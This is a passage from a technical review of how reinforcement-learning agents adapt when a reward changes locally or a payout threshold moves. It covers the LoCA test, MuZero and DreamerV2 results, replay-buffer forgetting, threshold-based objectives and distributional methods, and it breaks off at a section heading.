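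One such test is the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced for artificial agents in *The LoCA Regret*. Episodes end at either of two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 at first and 1 later. Reaching T2 always gives 2, and there are no other rewards.

Training has three phases. The agent first trains across the whole environment while T1 gives a reward of 4. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, without the agent being told, and every training episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. It can see the new reward there but gets no new experience of anywhere else. In the last phase, it trains across the whole environment again.

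### Why one reward reverses the policy almost everywhere

Suppose T1 is $d_1$ steps away and T2 is $d_2$ steps away. Before the change, T1 is the better destination if $4\gamma^{d_1} > 2\gamma^{d_2}$, which means

$$d_1 - d_2 < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount of 0.97 on a 25-by-4 grid. At that discount, the limit is 22.8 steps, so it is worth walking up to 22 extra steps to reach the place with twice the reward, which is T1 before the change and T2 after it. In a corridor of 25 squares with T1 and T2 at the ends, the better destination therefore changes on all 23 squares in between, apart from any inside the zone that the agent can't leave. With a discount of 0.9, the limit would be 6.6 steps and the better destination would change on only the seven middle squares, so the test needs a discount close to 1.

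A Q-learning agent cannot pass in the second phase, because it corrects only the entries it visits and the rest still lead it to T1. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) states that such adaptation is impossible without an internal world model. That is too strong unless the stored forecasts in successor features count as a model. An agent with successor features for two policies, one that goes to T1 and one that goes to T2, would only have to change one reward weight from 4 to 1. Generalised policy improvement would then send it to T2 from nearly everywhere.

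### MuZero's result

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much extra training an agent needed in the last phase. They paused training at regular intervals, started the agent about halfway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that goes to T2 from the first test onwards has a regret of 0.

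A tabular agent that learned a model and ran value iteration had a regret of 0, while Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps. The model-based agent's regret stayed at 0 when the experimenters made its model learn ten times more slowly, or added an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by five. Both changes slow learning in the earlier phases but don't affect what a good planner does afterwards.

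They then tested MuZero, a deep agent that searches ahead with a learned model and had achieved record scores on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 required the car to be almost stationary at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes each reward back along the agent's recent path. Five other settings of MuZero gave regrets between 2,460 and 6,120 steps. Another deep agent, PlaNet, never learned the task, probably because reaching either end takes 80 to 120 steps.

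MuZero was thus faster than an agent without a model but still needed experience that a planner would not. The size of its lead is hard to interpret because, as Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, the agent sees the whole environment again in the last phase, so better features or exploration could also speed up its learning. They therefore test agents during the second phase, from starting points throughout the environment, and check only whether performance gets close to the best possible. They draw no conclusion about an agent that never masters the first task.

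### When planning doesn't reach the rest of the environment

Wan and colleagues began with three tabular agents that all learned a model and updated one state's value per step. They differed in which state they updated and how far ahead the model predicted:

| Model predicts | State updated | Adapted in the second phase? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | Chosen at random | Yes |
| 1 step ahead | The agent's current state | No |
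| 2 steps ahead | Chosen at random | No |

The agents learned the first task about equally fast, so a comparison on that task alone would have missed the difference.

Wan and colleagues identify four failure modes, the first of which is updating only the current state. Even if the model is entirely correct, the planner never uses it to revise values elsewhere. Suppose the closed zone in the corridor covers the last three squares before T1. After the second phase, the square three steps from T1 has a correct value of 0.94, but the squares four, five and six steps away, which are outside the zone, keep their old values of 3.65, 3.54 and 3.43. These values rise towards T1, so the agent walks that way. At the edge of the zone, going in is worth 0.91 and turning back is worth 3.43, so it turns back. One step later it turns towards T1 again, and it repeats this until the episode ends.

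Both unsuccessful agents mostly moved back and forth in the tests and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better because it kept going to T1 and collected the remaining reward of 1, which shows that correcting a few values can be worse than correcting none.

The second failure mode is a model that depends on the old policy. A two-step model takes only the agent's first action as an input, so its prediction depends on what the agent usually does next. In the first phase, the agent usually headed for T1, so the model learned that after a step towards T2 the agent tends to end up back where it started. A planner using this model cannot construct a route to T2, even if it is given both rewards. A single set of successor features has the same weakness.

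Van Seijen and colleagues had measured this effect with models that predicted different numbers of steps ahead. The table shows regret on the new task, measured in training steps, for agents trained from scratch and agents that had already completed the first two phases.

| Model predicts | Starting from nothing | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
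| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Looking further ahead made the agent learn a single task faster but adapt much more slowly. The earlier training did not help the agent with the five-step model. All three agents updated only the value of their current state, which explains why even the one-step model had some regret.

Either of two faults could explain MuZero's result. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that its predictions depend on its old policy, while Wan and colleagues attribute the result partly to a value function that learns only from states the agent has visited. Neither team modified MuZero to test which fault matters more.

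### Old data that mislead and old data that the agent needs

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet uses its learned model to search for a good sequence of actions. DreamerV2 generates imagined experience with its model and trains a policy and a value function on it. The agents controlled a simulated two-jointed arm, which they saw as 64-by-64-pixel images. The arm earned a reward for every step that its tip spent on either of two targets, and it couldn't leave the area around one of them, T1, once it had entered.

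Both agents train their models on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recorded steps. In one version of the test, the buffer kept everything from the first phase. In the other, the experimenters emptied it at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. Neither agent adapted in either version.

DreamerV2's reward predictions show why it failed to adapt. With the full buffer, it still predicted too high a reward at T1 because many of the recordings in the buffer showed the old reward. When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the experiment, it predicted about 2.5 instead of 1. This is the third failure mode, stale data. With the emptied buffer, the prediction at T1 was correct, but the predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. This is the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained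 only on new data loses what it learned from the old.

New data are slow to correct predictions learned from a buffer full of old data. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 recordings of arriving at T1 for a reward of 4, the reward there is now 1, and the model predicts the average. The agent needs 2,000 new arrivals before the prediction falls to 2, the reward at T2, and 29,000 before it is within 0.1 of the true value. A smaller buffer would drop the old recordings of T1 sooner. But an ordinary buffer discards its oldest entries first, and the recordings of T2 are just as old, so the agent would also lose the data it needs to remember T2.

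In one environment used by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, an 8-by-8 grid with only 256 distinct states, a few buffers briefly avoided this dilemma. With the two largest ordinary buffers, the agent nearly reached the best performance in the second phase and then got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to the buffer discarding first-phase recordings, but that can't explain the result for the larger buffer, which had room for all 1.8 million steps and discarded nothing. By the end, only one in six of its recordings came from the first phase, so the model trained mostly on steps near T1. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this imbalance as a separate problem, because random sampling carries it over into the model.

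How much weight should an agent give to old data? Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive an answer for a single unknown number, which could be the reward at T1. Suppose the agent has $n_o$ old observations and $n_f$ fresh ones, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the true value has moved by $M$. The weight on the old average that minimises the expected squared error is

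$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}.$$

With 1,000 old observations, one fresh one and a noise variance of 0.25, the best combined weight for the old observations is 0.999 if the reward has not changed. If the reward has dropped by 3, as it does at T1, the best weight is 0.027. The LoCA agent therefore needs a low weight at T1 and a high one everywhere else, but a full buffer applies a weight of about 0.999 everywhere and an emptied buffer applies 0 everywhere.

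### Three ways out

The first agent with function approximation to adapt to a local change of reward was a modified version of linear Dyna, which Wan and colleagues tested on Mountain Car. Its model and value function are linear in features that each cover a small patch of positions and speeds, so a correction at T1 hardly affects predictions elsewhere and the agent forgets little. The model can also learn from each new step without a replay buffer, so it doesn't train on stale data.

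The original linear Dyna still failed, because it planned from feature vectors that didn't correspond to real states. Wan and colleagues added a planning buffer, which stores the features of states the agent has visited, and updated the values of those states instead. The agent then reached nearly the best possible return in the second phase, including when its moves were partly random. The planning buffer holds states but no rewards, so its contents don't become outdated when the reward changes.

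This solution depends on features chosen by hand. Mountain Car has only two state variables, but covering images with small patches would take far too many features. When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the agent failed again with every buffer size they tried, and even when half of each training sample came from steps that had earned a reward. With longer training in the second phase, the network would eventually forget the reward at T2 completely.

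Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the buffer instead. In their local-forgetting buffer, a new recording can push out only an old recording from nearby:

1. Before the main training, the agent moves at random and trains a network to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other.
2. When a new recording arrives, the agent finds all stored recordings whose starting states lie within a fixed distance of the new one.
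3. If their number has reached a set limit, the agent deletes the oldest of them.
4. It then stores the new recording.

New experience near T1 replaces the old rewards at T1, while the recordings of T2 stay in the buffer. With this buffer, a version of Dyna with neural networks came close to the best return on both Mountain Car and the small grid, after failing with ordinary buffers of every size. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 recordings, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

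PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, the method blanks out the outdated reward and keeps the rest of the recording, which still shows accurately how the arm moves because only the reward has changed. Both agents then adapted, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved to new positions in every episode. Its predicted reward at T1 was about 1, the correct value.

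The method has several limits, most of which Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge. The agent first behaves randomly to learn which states are close to each other, which works only if random behaviour reaches all the important places. The learned distances then stay fixed, so they could become wrong if the dynamics changed. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and harder tasks might also need better planning. The simplest implementation compares each new recording with the whole buffer.

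Alver and colleagues divide up the model as well. Their agent groups states by the rewards they give and assigns each group its own partial model and recordings. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit a group, the agent deletes that group's recordings and retrains only that group's model. A version that needs fewer resources uses one shared network with a separate reward output for each group, and trains only the affected output after a change.

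In every run, the agents settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. They adapted much faster than the same underlying agents did with a local-forgetting buffer on the same tasks. Compared with an ordinary agent, keeping three full models took three times the memory and running time, while the shared network took about the same. The methods ranked much the same when Alver and colleagues made the test harder, first by adding noise to all the rewards and then by making the zone around T1 slippery after the change.

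Grouping states by reward suits LoCA unusually well, because T1 and T2 start with different rewards and the whole of T1 changes at once. On the ladder with the threshold at 3, cashing in gives the same reward at levels 3, 4 and 5, so the agent could put all three in one group. If the threshold then rose to 5, a failure at level 3 would delete the recordings of level 5, where the reward hasn't changed. The classifier might also miss the failure, because it learns to flag rewards that the agent has never seen, and the agent has already seen a reward of 0 at the lower levels.

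A statistical test could decide separately for each reward how much history to keep. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) analyses a tabular agent whose environment can change at known times. For each state and action, the agent starts with its most recent data and adds older periods one by one. It stops when no single average reward fits the confidence intervals for all the stretches of history considered so far. It does the same for each set of transition probabilities, then plans with the resulting model. If at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries change each time, keeping about $1/\epsilon$ past periods is enough for the paper's guarantee.

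In simulations with 50 states and 4 actions, separate histories gave a lower average loss than one common length of history for the whole model. The loss was 65 per cent lower when one reward and one set of transition probabilities changed at a time, and 28 per cent lower when four of each changed. The guarantee doesn't cover the LoCA test, because it assumes that the agent knows when changes can happen and can sample every state and action in every period. The LoCA agent gets no signal of a change and sees only the zone around T1.

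### What is known about newer world models

The LoCA experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and mainly test MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Studies of newer agents, mainly DreamerV3, have changed the dynamics or the whole task, so they give only indirect evidence of how these agents would adapt to a changed reward.

Large changes to an environment's rules hurt DreamerV3's performance. *Mars* (2024) tested agents trained in Crafter, a survival game, in worlds that broke some of its rules. Their average reward fell from 11.5 in the original game to 5.3 when the terrain had changed, and to 1.2 when all three kinds of rule had changed. With further training, a world-model agent can recover from smaller changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), such an agent driving a real scale-model car needed about 10,000 steps to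 adjust to a single change in the car's dynamics. That paper left changes to the reward for future work.

Yang and colleagues measured how stale data affects DreamerV3, using a simulated walking robot. They weakened its motors, disabled one of them, or switched the motors between normal and weak every 20,000 frames. The table shows the average return afterwards with a buffer that kept everything, one that kept only the newest 10,000 steps, and one that kept a varied sample of old experience.

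| Change | Everything | Newest 10,000 steps | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors switch back and forth | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Stale data are still a problem for a newer agent, since discarding them nearly doubled its return after a permanent change. But discarding data hurt performance when the old conditions came back, and also when nothing had changed. The same would presumably hold for rewards. If T1 went back to giving 4, an agent that had deleted its old recordings would have to learn that reward again. However, the robot in these tests could collect new experience wherever it went, so the short buffer was less likely to cause the kind of forgetting that ruined DreamerV2's predictions for T2.

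Even with a correct model, an agent may fail to adapt. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all the recordings. The agent forgot one of the four tasks in all three runs, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. Yet its model still distinguished successful steps in that task from unsuccessful ones as well as when it had first learned them. Its value estimates for the old states also stayed high, and only its policy had got worse. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that a world-model agent forgot earlier tasks much as an agent without a model did, and suggests that its policy remained specific to one task even though its model might not be.

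Nijjer then froze the model and tried to recover the lost skill using only imagined experience. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined attempts succeeded in all three. When the agent did this imitation training regularly while learning later tasks, it kept all four skills.

This suggests a failure that the four LoCA modes don't cover, in which the model and values are right but the policy doesn't follow them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three runs per method on small tasks. The tasks also didn't contradict one another, so the old recordings never became wrong. In the LoCA test, a buffer that never deletes anything would keep the old reward of 4 at T1 along with the useful data.

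## What happens when a payout threshold moves?

Moving the ladder's threshold by one level changes the reward in only one place, so the change is as local as the one in the LoCA test. The agent can still lose its whole return, because the reward may change where the agent stops.

### Why the best policy stops at the edge

Discounting reduces the payout by a tenth for every extra climb, and levels above the threshold give no larger payout, so the best policy is to cash in at the threshold. If the threshold then rises by even one level, the agent cashes in too early and gets nothing.

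A graded reward has no such threshold. If the reward on the ladder were 2 for every level climbed, the best policy would be to climb to the top, with a return of 5.90. Reducing the reward by 2 at every level above the ground would lower that return to 4.72, but climbing to the top would still be the best policy.

The table shows what the old policy for threshold 3 earns from level 0 after the threshold moves.

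| New threshold | Best policy | Old policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.29 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |

When the threshold rises, even by one level, the old policy gets no return. It falls slightly further short of the best return after a rise of one level than after a rise of two, because the best return is higher after the smaller rise. When the threshold falls by $m$ levels, the agent still collects the payout, but $m$ steps late, so it loses a fraction $1 - 0.9^m$ of the best return. This loss is 10 per cent for one level and 27 per cent for three.

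When the threshold drops, the agent's unnecessary climbs only delay the payout, because they are safe. If each climb had a one-in-four chance of ending the episode with nothing, a single unnecessary climb would reduce the expected return by 32.5 per cent.

An agent that suspects the threshold has risen can guard against this by climbing further than it needs to. Stopping at level 4 instead of level 3 reduces the return by a tenth, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the threshold has risen to 4 is above 10 per cent. If thresholds 1 to 5 are all equally likely and the agent can't tell which applies, its best plan is to go to the top every time. This always earns 5.90, while stopping at level 3 earns 4.37 on average.

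### When the features cannot express a threshold

Suppose an agent knows the new payout at every level and plans perfectly, but its reward model describes each cash-in by only two numbers, the constant 1 and the level. No weighted sum of these two features jumps at a threshold. Di Ventura and colleagues note that an agent with successor features can still use the weights that minimise the mean squared error. If all six levels count equally, the fit produces these rewards:

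| Threshold | Fitted payout | Best level to stop | Agent stops at | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.76 + 1.43 × level | 1 | 5 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 + 2.29 × level | 2 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 3 | –1.43 + 2.57 × level | 3 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 4 | –2.38 + 2.29 × level | 4 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 5 | –1.90 + 1.43 × level | 5 | 5 | 0 |

To see why the agent always goes to the top, let $p$ be the fitted payout at its current level and $b$ the slope of the line. One more climb is worth it if

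$$0.9\,(p + b) > p, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < 9b.$$

The flattest lines have a slope of 1.43, so $9b$ is at least 12.86. The highest fitted payout below the top is 10.48, at level 4 with threshold 1. The agent therefore climbs from every level and earns 5.90 for every threshold from 1 to 5. The same plan suits an agent that doesn't know which threshold applies, so the agent gains nothing from knowing the new payouts.

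Different weights on the same two features could give a better policy. If the fitted payout were 6.5 plus the level, cashing in at level 2 would be worth 8.5 and climbing on 8.55, while at level 3 cashing in would be worth 9.5 and climbing on 9.45. The agent would therefore stop at level 3, the best choice for threshold 3. But this line fits the payouts much less accurately, with a total squared error of 174 compared with 34 for the least-squares line. Similar lines exist for the other thresholds. Here the most accurate reward model leads to a worse policy than an inaccurate one. To find the better weights, however, the agent would have to compare the returns of different policies instead of running a single regression.

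With one feature per level, the agent can represent every threshold exactly, but it learns nothing about level 4 from a success at level 3. It therefore needs a cash-in at all six levels to learn all the payouts. An agent that knows the reward has a threshold can infer from a success at level 3 that levels 4 and 5 also pay, and from a failure there that levels 0 to 2 don't. It can find any threshold from 0 to 5 in at most three cash-ins by testing near the middle of the remaining range each time.

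If the outcome is continuous, such as a distance or a sales figure, no finite list of features can express every possible threshold. A designer can divide the range into bins with one feature each, but if a threshold falls inside a bin, outcomes on either side of it within that bin have the same features but different payouts.

### The threshold as an input

A universal value function can take the threshold $k$ as an extra input. Two of the values it must learn depend on $k$ in very different ways. From level 0, the best return is

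$$V^*(0,k) = 10 \times 0.9^k,$$

while cashing in at level $\ell$ is worth

$$Q^*(\ell,\text{cash in},k) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } k \le \ell,\\ 0 & \text{if } k > \ell.\end{cases}$$

When the threshold moves, the value of the best policy changes gradually because the policy adapts and still collects the payout, just one step earlier or later. The value of a fixed action can change abruptly because that action either earns the payout or doesn't.

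Linear interpolation between thresholds 3 and 5 therefore estimates the best return for threshold 4 well, giving 6.60 when the true value is 6.56. But, as in the earlier interpolation example, its estimate for cashing in at level 4 is so low that the agent keeps climbing. Checking only the value at the starting state would show an error of less than 1 per cent and would not reveal that the resulting policy loses 10 per cent of the best return.

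Training on more closely spaced thresholds improves the estimate of the best return much more than the estimate of the cash-in value. Halving the gap between training thresholds cuts the error in the best return to about a quarter. The error in the cash-in value can still be nearly the whole payout when the threshold is just above the agent's level, although it affects a range of thresholds only half as wide. A neural network can fit a steeper step than a straight line can, but two training thresholds don't determine where the step should fall between them.

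Di Ventura and colleagues write that a description of the task should keep all the relevant information about the reward and be smooth enough for the network to generalise. On the ladder, the threshold contains all of this information, but the best action changes abruptly as the threshold moves.

A better input is the difference between the level and the threshold, $d = \ell - k$. Cashing in is worth 10 if $d$ is at least 0 and nothing otherwise. Climbing is worth 9 if $d$ is at least $-1$ and $10 \times 0.9^{-d}$ if it is lower. The value of cashing in still jumps, but always at $d = 0$, so the agent needs to learn the jump only once.

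Training on thresholds 3 and 5 covers every difference (level minus threshold) from –5 to 2, and threshold 4 only needs those from –4 to 1, so even a table with one row per difference would give the exact values. The table would also handle threshold 1, for which linear extrapolation sent the agent up to level 3. With the table, the agent would start at a difference of –1, climb once and cash in at 0.

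This works because climbing has the same effect at every level. If the upper part of the ladder were slippery, the agent would need to know its level as well as the difference.

### Targets for a running total

Many thresholds apply to a total that builds up over time, such as a travel-time budget or the minimum score for reaching the next stage of a game. Suppose an agent has two betting rounds left. In each, it can take a safe bet that pays 1 or a risky bet that pays 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. It succeeds if its total reaches a target.

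The risky bet has the higher mean, 1.2, so an agent that maximises its expected total always takes it. The table compares this policy's chance of reaching each target with the best possible chance.

| Target | Best chance | Always taking the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Two safe bets always reach 2. To reach 3, the agent needs at least one win from two risky bets, which has probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Reaching 4 requires one safe bet and one win, and reaching 5 requires two wins.

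Let $P_n(x)$ be the best chance of collecting at least $x$ more in $n$ rounds. Then

$$P_n(x) = \max\big\{P_{n-1}(x-1),\;\; 0.4\,P_{n-1}(x-3) + 0.6\,P_{n-1}(x)\big\},$$

where $P_0(x)$ is 1 if $x \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. The first option is the safe bet and the second is the risky one.

With one round left, an agent that needs 1 more should take the safe bet, because it is certain to succeed. An agent that needs 3 more should take the risky bet, because the safe one is certain to fail. Both agents face the same bets in the same round, so the round number alone can't determine the best action.

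In the two-round game, an agent that ignores its total can still achieve the best chance, because for each target, some fixed pair of bets is optimal. This is no longer true with three rounds and a target of 5. The best policy starts with a risky bet. If that bet wins, two safe bets complete the total. If it loses, the agent needs two wins in a row. This policy succeeds with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.496$, while the best fixed sequence, one risky bet and two safe ones, succeeds with probability 0.40. The state must therefore include the total so far, or equivalently the amount still needed.

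When the state includes the total, the target becomes an ordinary payout threshold. The total corresponds to the ladder's level, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it finishes at or above the target, so its expected reward equals its probability of success. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses a similar conversion for agents that must reach a target set of states before entering a forbidden set.

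*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) includes the amount still needed in the state and shows that standard algorithms such as Q-learning can then learn to maximise the chance of success. In the main application, a driver wants to arrive within a time budget. The best road can depend on how much time is left, and a reliable route may take longer on average than the alternatives.

For an agent with this kind of state, moving the target only changes the input. If the target in the betting game rises from 3 to 4, the agent adds 1 to the amount it still needs and looks up the action for that amount, even halfway through the game. It needs no new learning if training covered that amount. The higher target lowers its best chance of success from 0.64 to 0.40, a kind of trade-off that Farhi calls "the price of reliability".

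*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) describes a method that moves the target deliberately. The method finds the policy whose total reward is least likely to fall at or below a target. It then resets the target to that policy's value at risk, the level its total reward has a chosen probability of not exceeding, and repeats the search to find better policies.

When the target falls, an agent that keeps aiming for the old one can miss the payout as well as waste time. The best policy for target 3 takes a risky bet and, if it loses, another. If the target drops to 2, this policy still succeeds only 64 per cent of the time, although two safe bets would always succeed. The ladder agent lost only a tenth from a one-level drop because overshooting didn't put its payout at risk.

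Discounting complicates the conversion to a standard problem. Farhi's general equation subtracts each reward from the amount still needed and multiplies the next chance of success by $\gamma$, which is exact only without discounting. If the target applies to a discounted total, later rewards contribute less, so the remaining amount must be divided by $\gamma$ after every step, and the chance of success should not be discounted.

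The new reward may also be hard to learn from. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a car that receives a reward only if it reaches a final destination within its travel budget, and notes that this reward specifies the right policy but may be poor for learning and exploration.

### What a stored distribution adds

An agent that has stored the whole distribution of a policy's returns can calculate the policy's chance of reaching any target. For example, always taking the risky bet returns 0 with probability 0.36, 3 with probability 0.48 and 6 with probability 0.16, so its chance of reaching 4 is 0.16. The agent couldn't calculate this from the mean return of 2.4 alone.

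Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine stored distributions with a running total that they call the stock. The stock starts at minus the target. After each step, the agent adds the reward and divides the sum by $\gamma$:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The agent predicts the distribution of its future return $G$ for each action, then takes the action with the highest expected value of $f(c_t + G)$, where the function $f$ represents the objective. If $f$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the agent maximises its chance of exceeding the target.

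Their guarantees depend on the objective and on whether the task has a fixed maximum number of steps:

| Objective | Limited steps, no discount | Limited steps, discounted | Unlimited steps, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance of exceeding the target by a fixed margin | Yes | No | No |
| Smallest expected shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The margin causes trouble because discounting rescales the stock. Multiplying by 0.9 keeps a positive number positive, but it can bring a number above 5 below 5. A designer can avoid this by including the margin in the target, so that the agent again only has to check whether the result is positive.

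In tasks with unlimited steps, an agent can fail for a different reason. Suppose the target is 0, and the agent can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait. Any positive return exceeds the target, however heavily discounted, so waiting once and then taking the reward is as good as taking it now. An agent that always breaks this tie by waiting never collects the reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule out such failures by requiring $f$ to have no jumps and a limited slope, but it is not known whether their method needs this condition.

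When rewards are not discounted and the number of steps is limited, the method covers every objective that is the expected value of some function of the final total. It also covers at least one objective that does not have this form, under which a policy is acceptable only if it is certain to reach the target. In the two-round betting game, such a policy exists for target 2 but not for the three higher targets.

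Minimising the expected shortfall has the broadest guarantee of the objectives, but it is a poor substitute for maximising the chance of success. With target 3, two safe bets always finish 1 short. Two risky bets reach the target with probability 0.64 and otherwise finish 3 short, for an expected shortfall of 1.08. An agent that minimises the expected shortfall therefore takes the safe bets and never reaches the target. Its chances of success for targets 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 0, 0.40 and 0. The two objectives agree whenever some policy is certain to reach the target, because the smallest expected shortfall is then zero.

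Ávila Pires and colleagues also extend generalised policy improvement (GPI) to stored distributions. Suppose the agent's library contains only "always safe" and "always risky", which both ignore the total. For target 4, the safe policy never succeeds and the risky policy succeeds with probability 0.16. The agent starts with the risky bet, and if it wins, it compares the policies again. It now needs only 1 more, so it switches to the safe policy, which is certain to succeed. An agent that stored only average returns would have had no basis for this switch. The combined policy reaches the target with probability 0.40, the best possible, and it is also the best policy for targets 2, 3 and 5.

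The team tested a deep agent, DηN, on 4-by-4 grids. In one test, the agent had to get as close as possible to a specified discounted return. The team used the same trained network for eight targets between –8 and 7, changing only the starting stock, and the average error was at most 0.15 for each target. This required varying the starting stock during training.

Another test asked the agent to finish quickly while keeping its return above a lower limit. Its behaviour generally changed in the right direction as the limit changed, but it often took too many steps. With a limit of 1, the best policy needs at most 8 steps, while the agent took 11.6 on average. These experiments show that one network can serve many targets, but they used graded penalties for missing the target, so they don't measure how well the agent maximises its chance of passing a sharp threshold.

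In a further test, the agent tried to exceed a high target return by as much as possible. If early bad luck made that target impossible to reach, every action had the same expected score and the agent moved at random. A sharp threshold creates the same problem. If the betting agent has a target of 5 and loses its first bet, it has no reason to prefer either action, so a designer who still cares about the total would need to add a second objective.

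### Limits on average behaviour

Forward-backward representations (FB) can in principle produce a policy for any reward, but these policies normally choose a single best action in each state. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, train a version with a bonus for random behaviour. By varying the strength of the bonus, they obtain policies ranging from completely random to nearly deterministic.

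The method covers general utilities, which are differentiable functions of how often a policy is expected to visit each state and action. Such a function can reward an agent for spreading its visits evenly or for matching another agent's behaviour. Given an objective, the agent samples 1,024 task vectors, estimates the visits each vector's policy would produce, and chooses the policy with the best score. With exact training and a large enough representation, some task vector gives a policy arbitrarily close to the best policy that depends only on the current state. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search will find that vector.

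The thresholds the team tested are limits on average visits. In one example, an agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. Its task is to be near a goal as much as possible but less than 90 per cent of the time. A deterministic policy is either always near the goal, which breaks the limit, or never there, so solving the task requires some randomness.

Ordinary FB scored 0 on this task, as did the soft version when it estimated visits from its own representation. When the soft version used a separate generative model to predict visits, its average score rose to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of 0.52 over three runs. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.40 without the generative model and 0.96 with it. The best policy again lies at the edge of a limit, so a small error in the estimated visits can turn a good score into a failure, which may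 explain why the results varied so much.

The soft version showed no clear advantage on tasks with a limit in tests on three simulated walking robots and a maze. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be good enough in some of these environments. Their theorem requires a differentiable objective, so it doesn't cover a hard limit, although the search can still score policies against one.

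With exact training, the soft version's behaviour provably changes smoothly with the task vector, while ordinary FB can switch abruptly. But the payout still jumps at its threshold. If the ladder's threshold is 4, an agent that stops at level 3 half the time earns nothing on those attempts.

A limit on average visits also differs from a target for the total in a single episode. Suppose one betting agent flips a coin at the start and then takes either two safe bets or two risky ones, while another flips a new coin before each bet. Both take each kind of bet half the time in each round, so their average visits are identical and no function of those averages can distinguish them. But the first agent reaches a target of 2 with probability 0.82, and the second with probability 0.61.

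If the state includes the total, the chance of success equals the expected number of times the agent finishes in a winning state. An ordinary reward can express this, so FB covers it in principle, even without the bonus for randomness. Bagatella and colleagues did not test this kind of target.

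## When does a learned policy go on pursuing the old reward?

A trained policy usually takes observations that don't include the reward as its input. The reward changes the policy's weights during training, but once training stops, a new reward can't affect what the agent does. If a designer freezes the ladder policy for threshold 3 and then raises the threshold to 5, the agent still cashes in at level 3 in every episode, no matter how often it fails.

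An agent can respond to a change only if it has some information about it. A designer can announce the change, for example by giving the policy the threshold as an input. Without an announcement, the agent may still infer a rise in the threshold from its missing payouts, but it cannot detect a fall to 2 while following the old policy. An agent that receives no rewards after training cannot detect any unannounced change.

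An agent may go on pursuing the old reward even if it keeps learning. Returning to random exploration helped Lehnert and colleagues' agent, but this only works if the agent gets a signal when its goal has moved.

### Detecting a change from the rewards received

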